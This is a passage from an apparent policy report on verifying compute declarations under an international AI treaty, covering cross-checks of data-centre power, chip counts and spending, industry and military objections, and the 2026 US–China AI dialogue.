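| Spending on AI data centres, state and private separately | National total | Revenue that foreign suppliers report from the country |
| Power contracts: plant, buyer, start date | 50 MW | The power seller's accounts |
| Leases: landlord, tenant, length | 10 MW of IT power | Documents from the landlord's lenders |
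| Chip users: who rents, from whom, how much | 10,000 H100e | The cloud company's revenue from that customer |

Satellite images become reliable for sites of about 10 MW or more, and adding up an owner's smaller sites would cover a project split among them. A thousand H100e cost about $30 million with their servers and networking, so a threshold of that size would exempt most universities and small companies. The treaty would also need a single definition of spending. Microsoft's broad definition, which counts equipment when it arrives, would fit best with the chip and site lists.

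The items also check each other. Suppose a state declares sites with 1,200 MW of IT power, 600,000 H100e, and $45 billion spent on them so far:

1. At 860 H100e per megawatt, the sites could hold about 1,032,000 H100e, or 432,000 more than the state declared.
2. The buildings would cost $14.4 billion at $12 billion per gigawatt. The declared chips would fill 0.7 GW, which costs $18.1 billion to equip at $26 billion per gigawatt. Together that is $32.5 billion.
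3. The other $12.5 billion would equip another 0.48 GW, or about 413,000 H100e.

Judging by its power and spending, the state seems to have left out more than 400,000 H100e. But a state using chips as inefficient as Huawei's, at 480 H100e per megawatt, would need the full 1,200 MW for 576,000 H100e and spend $45.6 billion, if Epoch's cost per gigawatt holds for those chips. An honest declaration from that state would look almost the same. Inspectors could tell the two cases apart by checking which chips are in the racks, so the declaration has to list chip models and the treaty has to allow visits.

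The last column of the table is weakest for a state that makes its own chips, because the only fully independent sources would then be the satellite images and the records of any equipment the state still buys abroad.

### Objections

Companies object that reports would give away trade secrets, and a survey in Texas gives unusually direct evidence of how much they care. In 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions to over 400 data-centre projects. About 95% answered in confidence, but when ERCOT asked for permission to publish individual answers, only six had agreed by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thinks part of the reason is that developers don't want to publish their exact locations, so it will ask for the county instead. Confidential reporting is therefore a realistic way to meet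 the objection, and the chemical weapons inspectorate already works that way, with rules on who may see each company's data. But analysts such as Epoch's couldn't check confidential answers, so a treaty body would have to check them itself or publish enough totals for others to try.

Some objections concern what governments would do with the data. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents technology companies, calls European performance standards for data centres premature and possibly harmful. It objects more to rating sites than to reporting on them, so its objection wouldn't apply to a treaty that covered only the number of chips and megawatts.

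Military sites are harder to bring under reporting rules. With an exemption like the European one for defence, a state could legally avoid reporting its whole frontier project by moving it to a military site. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty use "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment and remove papers before a visit. An AI treaty could let states declare only the total chips and power at their military sites and allow visits on the same terms. The United States might still refuse, since its intelligence agencies don't publish even their spending on computers, and it would be asking China to accept the same visits.

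A list of data centres could also help an enemy choose targets. India and Pakistan have dealt with this since 1992 by giving each other a list of their nuclear installations every January, under an agreement not to attack them. Public databases already give the coordinates of most large American AI sites, so declaring those would reveal little, though a declaration would reveal more about Chinese sites. A state that fears an attack could give locations only to the treaty body, but its rivals would then have to trust that body to notice omissions.

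Declarations can help expose governments that lie, although critics argue that they bind only honest ones. North Korea's false declaration allowed inspectors to show that it had lied. A government that lies also has to keep its reported sites, chips, spending and power consistent with each other every year, and with its suppliers' own reports. Honest mistakes are more awkward to handle. Epoch double-counted Oracle's chips, which added about a million H100e to its world total. If careful researchers can make an error that large, a treaty body would need a way to query figures without accusing anyone.

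The burden of electricity surveys on companies looks modest. EIA expects each filer to spend about nine hours a year on its form, which costs $827 at the agency's hourly rate. Commerce expected its cluster rule to affect only a few "well-resourced technology companies", Hinckley Allen reports. A threshold of 16 H100e would also reach university laboratories and start-ups with a couple of servers. Requiring chip makers and server assemblers to report each sale could spare these buyers some of the paperwork, but they would still have to report when they resold or moved the chips.

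### The US–China dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The US government calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that they were due to advance in Shenzhen, around the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18–19 November.

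Before leaving for China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims of the US-China AI talks were to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and have each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He had earlier suggested that later rounds could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. Neither list includes declarations of chips, data centres or spending.

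The only reporting the US and Chinese governments have publicly discussed is of AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

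The US government would have trouble completing a declaration of compute even if it wanted to. EIA's survey could produce its first national list of sites in 2027, but the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which protects the answers, allows the agency to use them only for statistics. To give the list to a treaty body, the government would have to collect the same information again under another law.
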